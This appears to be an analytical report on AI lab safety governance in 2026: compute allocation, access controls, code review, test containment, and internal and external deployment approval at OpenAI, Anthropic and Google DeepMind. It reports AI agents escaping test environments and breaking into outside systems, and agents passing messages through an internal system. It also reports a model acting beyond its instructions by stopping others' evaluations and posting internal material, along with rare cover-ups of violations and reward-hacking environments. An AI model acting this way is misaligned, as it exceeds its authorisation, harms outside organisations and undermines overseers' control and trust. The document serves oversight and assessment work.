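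Sutskever left the same week. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups, less than a year into a four-year programme. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike in a statement printed in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*. The statement's last paragraph says that they take their role very seriously and carefully weigh feedback, but it does not address Leike's complaint about compute.

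The former staff's account is believable because Leike put his name to part of it, but the claim about the size of the shortfall rests on anonymous sources. A monthly record of the chips the team used would have shown whether that claim was right. A better pledge would have promised a share of current compute, set a minimum for each quarter and named someone who could overrule a refusal.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

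In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, introduced with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic promises results, mostly by set dates, and must then find the people and chips to deliver them. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised compute without saying what the team would have to produce with it each year.

The goals cover preventing theft and sabotage, preventing dangerous uses, and getting models to behave as their training intended. They include monitoring riskier uses of models inside the company, according to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026). The goals aren't binding, so the pressure to meet them comes from publicity. A team leader who is short of engineers can tell the chief executive that, without more of them, the company will have to announce that it missed its date. This is a stronger argument than asking for a fair share, provided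 executives mind the embarrassment.

Of the goals Anthropic has declared met, the automated search for jailbreaks is the most convincing, because it required building a system that passed a test. The two goals it met by April could have taken very few people. Anthropic met the jailbreak goal almost three months early, which could mean either that the company put in more effort than planned or that the goal was easy.

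Anthropic can revise the goals, and it publishes updates on its progress and changes of approach. It may change a goal as a sensible response to new evidence or because it missed the original. To tell which, readers can compare the original wording and date with the new ones and check whether Anthropic announced the change before or after the deadline. The Roadmap also can't protect work that nobody has made a goal. A team with a promising but vague idea may lose its engineers to a team with a deadline.

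### What the labs paused in 2026

A delay is the bluntest way to shift resources, because it frees chips and people at once. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a text about slowing down, and some coverage made the texts sound more alike than they were.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which also outlines a law for frontier AI, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) reproduces the passage. Amodei wrote that the main purpose was to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to an Associated Press report, WPXI's *Anthropic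 delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They cited the competitive effect of the pause to argue for common standards, under which a careful company would not fall behind (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026) says OpenAI had taken "a similar step" with its next flagship model, but the NDTV Profit and News reports both describe a pause two months earlier, and OpenAI announced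 no new one.

OpenAI had also slowed down in August, which makes three episodes in four months:

| Lab and date | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned reinforcement learning run, still on hold on 18 August | To secure its research systems and extend monitoring |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work |
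| Anthropic, November to January | The start of pre-training for its next model | To meet a higher standard of alignment and security |

None of these decisions halted AI research. OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations in August, although Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, described the decision as a pause in "frontier training efforts". Exame reports that Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continues during its delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN story on Scripps News, reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei's paragraph on the delay and the Associated Press mention only pre-training, so the claim about releases needs better support.

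The September pause came after an OpenAI agent reached a public chatbot through a gap in the company's internet restrictions, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026). OpenAI also cancelled a release that month and redirected effort to making future models safer.

In August, the order in which OpenAI moved research jobs to more secure systems affected which work resumed first. OpenAI required many jobs to move before they could resume, and it moved safety and alignment work first. Other researchers had to wait longer, although nobody had ruled against their projects.

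Anthropic is also moving people. It had already transferred dozens of technical staff, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference (the running of trained models), to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 others are now following, including some senior technical leaders. The leaders are probably harder to spare, since few people can run a frontier training project. But Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, so the staff could move back.

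It is harder to say how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Investors do not seem to have minded, as the shares rose 15.9% that day. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training other models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that faking such a public pause would prompt someone to blow the whistle. That is somewhat reassuring, but only if the staff who know the training schedule would notice a fake and be willing to speak.

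### Asking for what the lab used

An assessor can avoid relying on a whistleblower by asking for records from before and after the decision. The request should match the claim:

| What the lab says | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| It reserves a share of compute for safety | Chip-hours that each safety project used each month, beside the lab's total for that month |
| It has moved engineers to safety | Their old and new teams, and where they were working six months later |
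| It delayed a training run | The schedule as it stood before the decision, and what ran on those chips instead |
| It met a safety goal | The goal's original wording, and the staff and compute it took |

The compute a team uses can differ a lot from the compute reserved for it. Suppose a safety team is allocated 1,000 chips for a 30-day month, or 720,000 chip-hours. If more urgent jobs take the chips for ten of those days, the team gets 480,000 chip-hours, but the allocation sheet still shows 1,000 chips. The assessor should therefore also ask how long safety jobs waited, who could interrupt them, and which requests managers refused or cut.

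An assessor also needs to check what the lab counts as safety work. OpenAI's 20% estimate for monitoring, for example, is not a share of its total compute, and none of it has to go to alignment research. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and publicising AI's risks. An assessor can't test that claim without a figure and a list of what it includes.

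Headcount is also becoming a weaker measure of effort because AI systems are doing more of the research. According to a University of Cambridge paper described by PYMNTS, Anthropic's AI systems completed 26% of its in-house AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A lab could move 100 engineers to safety while using most of its AI agents' time to build the next model. The assessor should therefore count the compute those agents use on each kind of work as well as the staff.

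Few outsiders can get such records now. Amodei notes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are independent assessors with access like an employee's. If that access includes the logs of the system that schedules computing jobs, an evaluator could check by the end of January what ran on the chips during the six weeks.

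## Controlling access, code changes and tests during research

Once a researcher has chips for a project, she still needs permission to read documents, open models, change code and run tests. A hypothetical researcher studying whether an unreleased model has become better at hacking would, within a week, encounter most of the everyday controls that OpenAI and Anthropic describe in public. The labs designed most of these controls to prevent theft, and in 2026 both found that they had paid too little attention to tests.

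### Reading about the model

A researcher needs to find out how her colleagues built a model, and possibly that the model exists. Anthropic's August Risk Report disclosed an internal model, Model 2, that the company has no plans to release. Mowshowitz's review, *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes the company describing it as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", one of Anthropic's strongest models.

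Labs protect such knowledge by compartmentalisation, giving people only the information their work requires. OpenAI's governance framework lists weights, training data and customer data among the assets it protects, but has no rule on who may read a model's design. In July, Anthropic decided to guarantee access to its unredacted Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees, which is a clearer example of compartmentalisation.

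Letting fewer people read a document lowers the chance of a leak, but also the chance that someone spots a danger its authors missed. Suppose that each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the document and a 1% chance of spotting such a danger.

| Readers | Chance of a leak | Chance that somebody spots the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 2% | 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% |
| 200 | 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18% | 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87% |

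Real readers aren't independent, because people on the same team tend to overlook the same things. It therefore matters who the 200 readers are, as well as how many there are. The right number also depends on the document. A lab can't take back a leaked design, so it should let few people see it. News that a test went wrong is much less useful to a rival, so a lab loses little by sending it to everyone who runs tests.

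### Opening the weights

OpenAI encrypts its models' weights, and its examples of access controls include multi-factor login, approval by more than one person and detailed logs. A researcher may not need a copy of the weights, because software can run many experiments on them without handing them over. OpenAI limits this route to authorised staff, caps how fast they can use it and regularly reviews who has it. However, it says only that it "may" log the granting of such access, so an assessor should ask to see that log.

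In May 2025 Anthropic listed two-person authorisation among its security measures, along with limits on how fast data can leave its network. The limits give the company more time to notice if someone is copying out a model's weights. For example, at a limit of 10 gigabytes an hour, copying 2,000 gigabytes of weights would take 200 hours, or more than eight days.

A sound procedure for two-person approval starts with a written request that gives the purpose, the narrowest access that would do, and an end date. The system grants access only after both people have signed, and removes it automatically on the end date. The hard part is choosing the second person. A teammate understands the request but may approve it in the hope of getting the same favour later, while a security officer is more independent but may not be able to tell whether the experiment needs the model weights.

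Approvals also become less effective as people have to give more of them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic cut the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). Standing access lets a person or program enter at any time without asking. Removing it leaves fewer accounts worth stealing, but it probably also means that someone has to review more requests.

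The best evidence on how people handle many approval requests comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which used to ask its user for permission at each turn. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention the more of them they saw. In a later experiment, 1,053 paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, while an automated check stopped 89%, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic to put AI in charge of reviewing Claude Code actions* (2026).

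Anthropic sells the automated check, and paid testers have less at stake than an engineer guarding real weights, but the gap is still very large. A lab should probably require human approval only for the few requests that deserve thought. Approvals given within seconds and a refusal rate near zero are signs that nobody is reading the requests. The security team can test this by planting a few requests that should be refused and counting how many are approved.

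A lab's controls also have to cover every way of accessing a model. Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that affected 133 million chats according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI screens both employees and contractors and monitors them for unusual activity. The section on confidentiality covers what a lab may do when it suspects a leak.

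### Changing the code

When a researcher changes code, such as the program that scores her test, a colleague traditionally reviews each change before she merges it into the shared code. This review catches bugs and keeps the team familiar with its own system.

At Anthropic this practice is under strain because AI agents write most of the code. *The 80% Threshold* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and that its engineers were merging roughly eight times as much per quarter as in 2021–2025. Changes to the company's shared code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September, according to @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, a Japanese summary of a company post. At ten minutes each, reviewing 30,000 changes would take 625 people a full eight-hour day.

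The team that builds Claude Code sorts changes by risk. Every change goes through automated tests, a review by Claude and a security review, and any unresolved finding blocks the change. One program then assigns a risk tier, and another can request human review even if the tier doesn't require it.

| Risk | Examples | Human approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal-only features | None |
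| Medium | Ordinary product changes, the automatic updater, the model's standing instructions | One |
| High | The riskiest code | Two |

The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, who may be the author, so it no longer expects a second person to review most of its code. As recently as March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call".

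Between June and September, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team had to reverse fell by over 40%. That is decent evidence that automated review catches ordinary bugs. It is much weaker evidence that review catches faults nobody notices, because nobody reverses a change that seems to work. Internal-only features fall in the lowest tier, so if a research team copied these rules, our researcher's scoring program might be merged without a human reading it. If the program had a fault that made the model look safer than it is, no customer would report it.

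Anthropic trains its models in reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring. A badly built environment can reward a model for cheating. By the spring of 2026, staff were producing environments faster than anyone could vet them. The company also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning in some runs, which may teach a model to hide what it is thinking. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April and rebuilt the review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and required recertification of every one that staff had fixed.

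Human reviewers contributed to the problem by dismissing some correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a flag. It could also require a written reason for each dismissal and have someone from another team reread a sample of the dismissals.

### Who answers for an agent's change

In the Claude Code team, a change's author and an on-call engineer, who rotates weekly, watch for problems after release. But "author" has become a loose term, because the person behind a change may have typed only a one-sentence instruction to an AI agent. By July, an agent that staff instruct through the chat program Slack was merging 65% of the team's product changes, according to the developer Simon Willison.

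In November Anthropic began offering customers agents that can approve routine changes under a policy file written by the team, according to ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*. When one of those changes does damage, at least three parties could be responsible, and each could reasonably blame the others: whoever requested the change, whoever wrote the policy, and whoever maintains the program used to assess the risk.

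It seems best to decide in advance who is responsible for an agent's changes. The person who starts an agent should answer for what it does, including changes they never read, and the owner of the policy should answer for allowing that kind of change without human review. The record of each change then needs both names and the version of the policy in force. No agent should be able to edit the policy that governs its own approvals.

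A lab that holds staff responsible for the agents they start must also keep them from starting poorly safeguarded ones by accident. Mowshowitz's list of mishaps from Anthropic's August Risk Report includes a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic has since said it is building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

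### Running the test

On Thursday she sets up a capture-the-flag test, where the model must break into practice machines and find a hidden piece of information. She switches off the safeguards that customers get, because the lab wants to know the model's full ability. Keeping the model contained therefore depends mostly on the test environment.

In 2026, test environments failed to do this at both labs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that models under test had entered the real systems of three organisations. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic's prompt told the models they had no internet access, but the machines were online. The two companies had misunderstood each other, and neither realised it until late July.

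Anthropic's account doesn't name anyone who had approved the set-up or whose job was to confirm that the network was closed. Anthropic concluded that carefully checking every connection beforehand, live monitoring or reading the records more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It followed a "blameless postmortem" approach, in which investigators look for causes rather than culprits, and committed to fixing the problems as if it alone were responsible. The blameless approach probably makes staff more candid about mistakes, and a lab that uses it can still make someone responsible for the next test.

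Anthropic had spent the spring on a company-wide security campaign. It moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. In its August post, Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". The campaign focused on systems with valuable assets. Practice networks full of fictional companies had seemed low-risk because they held nothing worth stealing, but they still posed a danger to outsiders.

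Anthropic paused its cybersecurity tests and has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to new practices:

- Verify before each evaluation that the environment is closed.
- Confirm that the model can solve the task, because agents facing an impossible one often look for other ways to finish it.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are off limits, as an instruction and not as a description of the environment.
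- Run a live monitor that ends a run and alerts a person when the model goes out of bounds.

The last two matter even when nobody has made a mistake about the network. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### The warning that did not travel

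In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the models got out of a closed environment through a software flaw, and somebody noticed early. Models under test reached the web on 26 May and an internal team spotted it, according to Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. The company's governance framework, published on 28 May, lists isolated environments with restricted outbound connections among its protections.

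OpenAI closed off that access, but agents kept getting online through June. They had also begun using an internal software system as a message board, and their traffic contributed to an outage in early July. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* reports that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or why agents talking to each other mattered. The leaders had the system rebuilt, but the agents got online again and broke into Hugging Face that month.

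This looks like a result of compartmentalisation. Formal secrecy may have had nothing to do with it, though, since an ordinary failure to pass on news would have had the same effect. Either way, anyone who repairs a shared system should be able to search a register of odd events reported by other teams, even if they can't see the experiments behind them.

OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan could supply entries for such a register. Staff can escalate an event under the plan, and the company then decides whether it counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. An assessor should ask whether anyone escalated the May discovery under the plan and what severity the company assigned it.

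OpenAI has since said it will connect its monitoring to tools that can stop an agent. In its report, quoted in The Western Journal's *OpenAI Program Escaped, Went on Hacking Spree, Exposed Other Company’s Confidential Info*, OpenAI maintains that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, though OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. The section on testing controls covers an outside review of this monitoring.

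### Reading the logs

A researcher's work leaves a record of access requests, code approvals and test transcripts, which neither she nor her AI agents should be able to alter or delete. In a 2025 comparison of labs, the Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lists an uneditable log of agents' actions as one example of a safeguard.

Anthropic could reconstruct its incidents from logs months later, but for most evaluations it had run only automated reviews on a sample of the transcripts. It searched for incidents in July because OpenAI had disclosed its own breach. The August Risk Report relies partly on automated monitoring to argue that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objected that the company had not noticed these runs until events at another lab prompted a search. That objection is hard to dispute, and although Anthropic has since expanded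 the monitoring, this answers it only if somebody acts on the findings.

The first search covered 141,006 runs but missed others. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar's office asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic could not, and later that month it disclosed a fourth, from January, which it had found after gathering transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. A lab that keeps a list of where its logs are would be more likely to search all of them the first time.

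Anthropic also changed its diagnosis of the incidents. In July it had called them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly, and that it had relied too heavily on their statements. Under the first diagnosis, Anthropic could have left the whole problem to the engineers who maintain test environments, so labs should set a date for someone who didn't run the test to review an early diagnosis.

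Monitoring works as a control only when it is part of somebody's job. For Thursday's test, the lab could require an on-call engineer to read every alert within fifteen minutes and let them end the run without asking the researcher, who may be reluctant to stop it after spending all week getting it to start.

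## Deciding whether a model may be used internally or released

After testing a model, a lab usually decides first whether its own staff may use it and then, often weeks later, whether customers may. Labs have written much more about releasing models than about using them internally, although a model can do damage inside the company before any customer sees it.

### Anthropic's procedure

The approval procedure in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy applies to the Risk Report, which covers every public model and the riskier internal ones. Experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether to approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards.

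As an exception, the board and the trust must both approve a case that relies heavily on comparison with rivals' risk. Anthropic must then also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. But the people who write the case choose its arguments, and if they argue that the absolute risk is low, they never trigger the stricter procedure. An assessor should ask for earlier drafts to see whether the writers removed a comparison with rivals.

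There is some evidence that the criticism happens. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of the February 2026 Risk Report, lists a draft of an internal review among the documents METR received. For a report on sabotage that month, Anthropic let an internal Stress-Testing Team read the passages it had removed from the public version and asked its reviewers whether the removals were appropriate.

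The critics can only advise, however. Anthropic published a review of its August Risk Report in which its own model, Claude, called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". According to The Next Web, Anthropic accepted that the criticisms were fair and that two of them deserved a fuller answer than time allowed, but it published the report anyway. The review also revealed that senior people had argued both for and against raising the risk level, which is more than most lab documents disclose about an internal disagreement. The company did raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as reported in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

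Most launches fall between Risk Reports. When a more capable model is ready, Anthropic uses a shorter version of the procedure, which it describes in Claude Mythos Preview's system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. Experts write up their findings and colleagues comment. Anthropic says the RSO alone then determines how the model changes the last report's analysis.

The RSO must approve relevant deployment decisions, so a refusal should in principle stop a launch. But the RSP does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO, or what happens if the RSO and the chief executive disagree. Anyone drafting a similar policy should settle both points, because a chief executive who can replace the RSO at will can probably get around a refusal.

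### OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has more steps, and it ties them to each deployment that could reach a new level of danger:

1. Testers run a set of automated evaluations and put the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) concludes that the model has crossed a capability threshold, concludes that it hasn't, or asks for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts.
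3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains.
4. The SAG recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or proposes stronger safeguards or different conditions for the launch.
5. The chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects the advice.
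6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The second step relies a lot on judgment. A low score on some tests can rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule out the possibility.

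OpenAI also asks the SAG to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. That discourages needless delay but also nudges the advisers towards letting the launch go ahead. The chair makes the group's final decision when one is needed, so a single recommendation can hide disagreement among the members. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for very sensitive material. The summary would be more useful to employees if it also recorded the members' disagreements.

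### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework named three bodies that might approve the plan for a model with a dangerous capability: its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. A model that had reached one of the framework's critical levels for misuse could go to general release only after an appropriate body found the written safety argument adequate.

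The councils' role looks stronger than the SAG's, because a council that approves a plan can also refuse it. But the councils are part of management. Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council in 2025, and the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework listed the councils only as examples, which left room to choose whichever one seemed most likely to agree.

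### Advice and veto

| Who reviews | Power over a launch | Who appoints them |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's internal critics | Advice | Not specified in the RSP |
| Anthropic's RSO | Approval of relevant decisions; joint decision with the chief executive on Risk Reports | Not specified in the RSP |
| Anthropic's board and LTBT | Veto if the case relies heavily on rivals' risk | Stockholders and the trust elect directors; trustees choose new trustees |
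| OpenAI's SAG | Advice | Chief executive or delegate |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Can delay a release | It is a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |
| Google DeepMind's councils | Approval | Not specified in the framework |

Giving experts only an advisory role makes one person answerable for the outcome and keeps the experts from stalling a launch by failing to agree. They may also speak more freely when their opinion doesn't settle the matter. However, an executive with a launch date can ignore them. A veto would prevent that, but if the chief executive picks the people who hold it, a lab may end up with reviewers who never use it. I would therefore look at who appoints the reviewers before their formal powers.

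A lab can get some of the benefit of a veto by making advice harder to reject. For example, it could let the chief executive overrule the SAG only after sending the board written reasons and the reviewers' original, unedited recommendation some days before launch.

The notice a safety committee gets before a release matters as much as its power to delay one. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reports that when OpenAI reorganized its board committee in September 2024, it removed Altman and gave the committee power to delay a release until safety concerns were dealt with. Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor, became chair, and the members included a retired general and a former Sony executive. Directors like these depend on management for the facts. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises them visibility into the process but sets no minimum period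 between receiving the papers and the launch. An assessor should ask when the directors received the papers for the last few models.

### Why internal use needs its own decision

A lab that reviews models only before release would never review those it keeps internal, such as Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release. Staff also tend to give a model more access than a customer could, including to the code and computing systems that the lab uses to build its next model. Anthropic warns in its RSP that a misaligned model inside an AI company could manipulate its successors' training and the evidence about whether they are safe. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered whether a model might copy itself out of the company or keep running inside it without authorisation.

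OpenAI's requirements for internal use depend on the type of danger. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. At the same level in biology and chemistry, it requires security controls, but it requires safeguards against misuse only before external deployment. At the High level for AI self-improvement, its guidelines list only security controls. Models at the Critical level in any of the three areas need safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them.

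These distinctions mostly make sense, since OpenAI's staff are less likely than outsiders to want a biological weapon. The treatment of self-improvement is harder to defend, because a model that greatly speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the lab, and protecting it from theft doesn't restrict how staff use it.

Anthropic's RSP relies more on explaining decisions after they are made. If the company starts using a riskier model internally between Risk Reports, the next report must explain how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. Neither this rule nor the 30-day deadline for a public analysis requires anyone to sign off before staff start using the model, although the RSO's general duty to approve deployments may cover internal use.

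In February 2026, Anthropic added a check for Mythos Preview. Staff could previously use a new version as soon as the results of tests run during training looked good enough. Anthropic kept the first usable version of Mythos Preview away from its internal coding agents for 24 hours. A team from alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran roughly a dozen quick assessments at once. For example, they replayed a week of real prompts from the company's coding agents, and security specialists tried to get the model to steal its own weights.

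The team found no sign of consistent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead. Research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and wide internal use began on 24 February.

The check missed the model's worst behaviour. During internal use, Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one, the model posted internal technical material on a public website against the user's wishes. In another, when a researcher asked it to stop one evaluation, it stopped every similar evaluation on the server, including other people's. Anthropic admitted that it had not known how risky the model was when it first gave staff access.

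Its later review found several reasons. The automated tester was bad at imitating very long working sessions. Only a small group could use the model, so they tried fewer kinds of work than the whole company would have. The short deadline also encouraged the team to look for blatant failures. Finally, some of the behaviour was very rare. Monitoring found clear attempts to cover up a violation in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code. Even if tests resembled ordinary work perfectly, 100,000 of them would have at most about a 10% chance of including such a case (1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰).

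Internal use tested the model better than the test itself did, so a lab that waits for complete evidence before letting staff use a model may never get it. The sensible response is to give staff access in stages, starting with a small group whose agents can't reach the public internet or sensitive systems, and to decide in advance which incidents would stop the next stage. This depends on good monitoring. Anthropic disclosed in its September system card that its internal monitoring later caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety measures.

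Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour check. It has also announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained AI to research future models, according to Scripps News, which gives it more time where the consequences could be largest. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also extended its review of safety arguments to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Amodei now wants the law to require a risk assessment before any frontier model is deployed internally, and to let regulators block the deployment, as Mathur reports.

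Anthropic published its analysis of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after staff began using the model and after some outside pilot users had tried early versions. Whether that was late depends on when Anthropic determined that the risks were significantly greater, and on whether giving a model to selected companies counts as deploying it publicly. A policy should treat limited release as a separate category with its own deadline.

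Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available because of its skill at hacking, and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. The company said its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, so the most cautious choice about the model came from company leaders' judgment rather than the formal rule.

### GPT-4o: a week of testing

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe* (2024), citing people familiar with the launch, reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Staff had received invitations to the launch party before the tests began. One person told the paper that they had "basically failed at the process".

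OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the preparedness team said that the tests had been sufficient, but that the company was rethinking its approach because this had not been the best way to do it.

Both sides could be right, since a hurried test can still give the correct answer. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported claims that staff had worked 20-hour days without time to check their work, and that later analysis found the model exceeded an internal standard for persuasion. The system card, published in August, rated persuasion as a medium risk, and OpenAI's rules at the time allowed it to release a model with that rating. The evidence that OpenAI released a model it should have stopped is therefore weak, but there is much stronger evidence that it had already decided on the launch date, and a test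 can't do much good if nobody is prepared to delay the launch.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra from release in September 2026. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its task and its authorisation, or for telling users what it had done, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The model was also less likely than earlier ones to give up on difficult work. OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the need to stay within scope, since a model that tries harder to get past obstacles may also do things it isn't authorised to do.

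*OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that researchers had raised the concerns and that OpenAI decided on the delay the day before its annual developer conference. That timing is fairly good evidence that a safety objection could override a commercial deadline. However, the decision also came the day before AI executives were to meet President Trump under pressure over safety, so caution had some political value. Jain's quoted remarks describe the model's behaviour but not what the SAG advised, and an assessor would need a record of that advice to judge the procedure.

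### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review and approve their most capable models before either company deployed them. This approval requirement gave it more formal power than a group like the SAG. Three disputes show how a company can bypass such a board without overruling it.

The best documented case is a Microsoft test in India. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in Bing there in 2022 without the joint board's approval. Microsoft first denied that the test had used the model, then confirmed that some results had come from an early version of GPT-4 and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

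Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), in the Wall Street Journal, describes how OpenAI's directors found out about the test. An employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it.

In Hagey's second case, from the same winter, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, asked for the documents and found that the joint board had approved only one. In the third case, Altman told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that the legal department considered GPT-4 Turbo exempt from the review. She checked with the company's top lawyer, who told her he had not said that.

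Much of this comes from people who had fallen out with Altman, and he may remember the conversations differently. But Microsoft confirmed the missing review in India, and a document could settle the other two claims. In each case, people had no reliable way to learn whether the joint board had approved something. A lab should have the approving body send its decisions, including any exemptions, directly to the directors. It should also make the deployment software check for a signed approval, so that an engineer can't start even a small public test without one.

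### Claude Opus 4: stricter safeguards as a precaution

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, although it did not know whether the model had crossed the threshold for helping people make biological or chemical weapons. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and Responsible Scaling Officer, said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to use the model to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

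The rule in force at the time made this choice easier. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. If the experts were too uncertain to make that case, Anthropic had reason to tighten the safeguards without proving the model dangerous. A rule that required such proof would have allowed the model's release under the old safeguards while the experts still disagreed.

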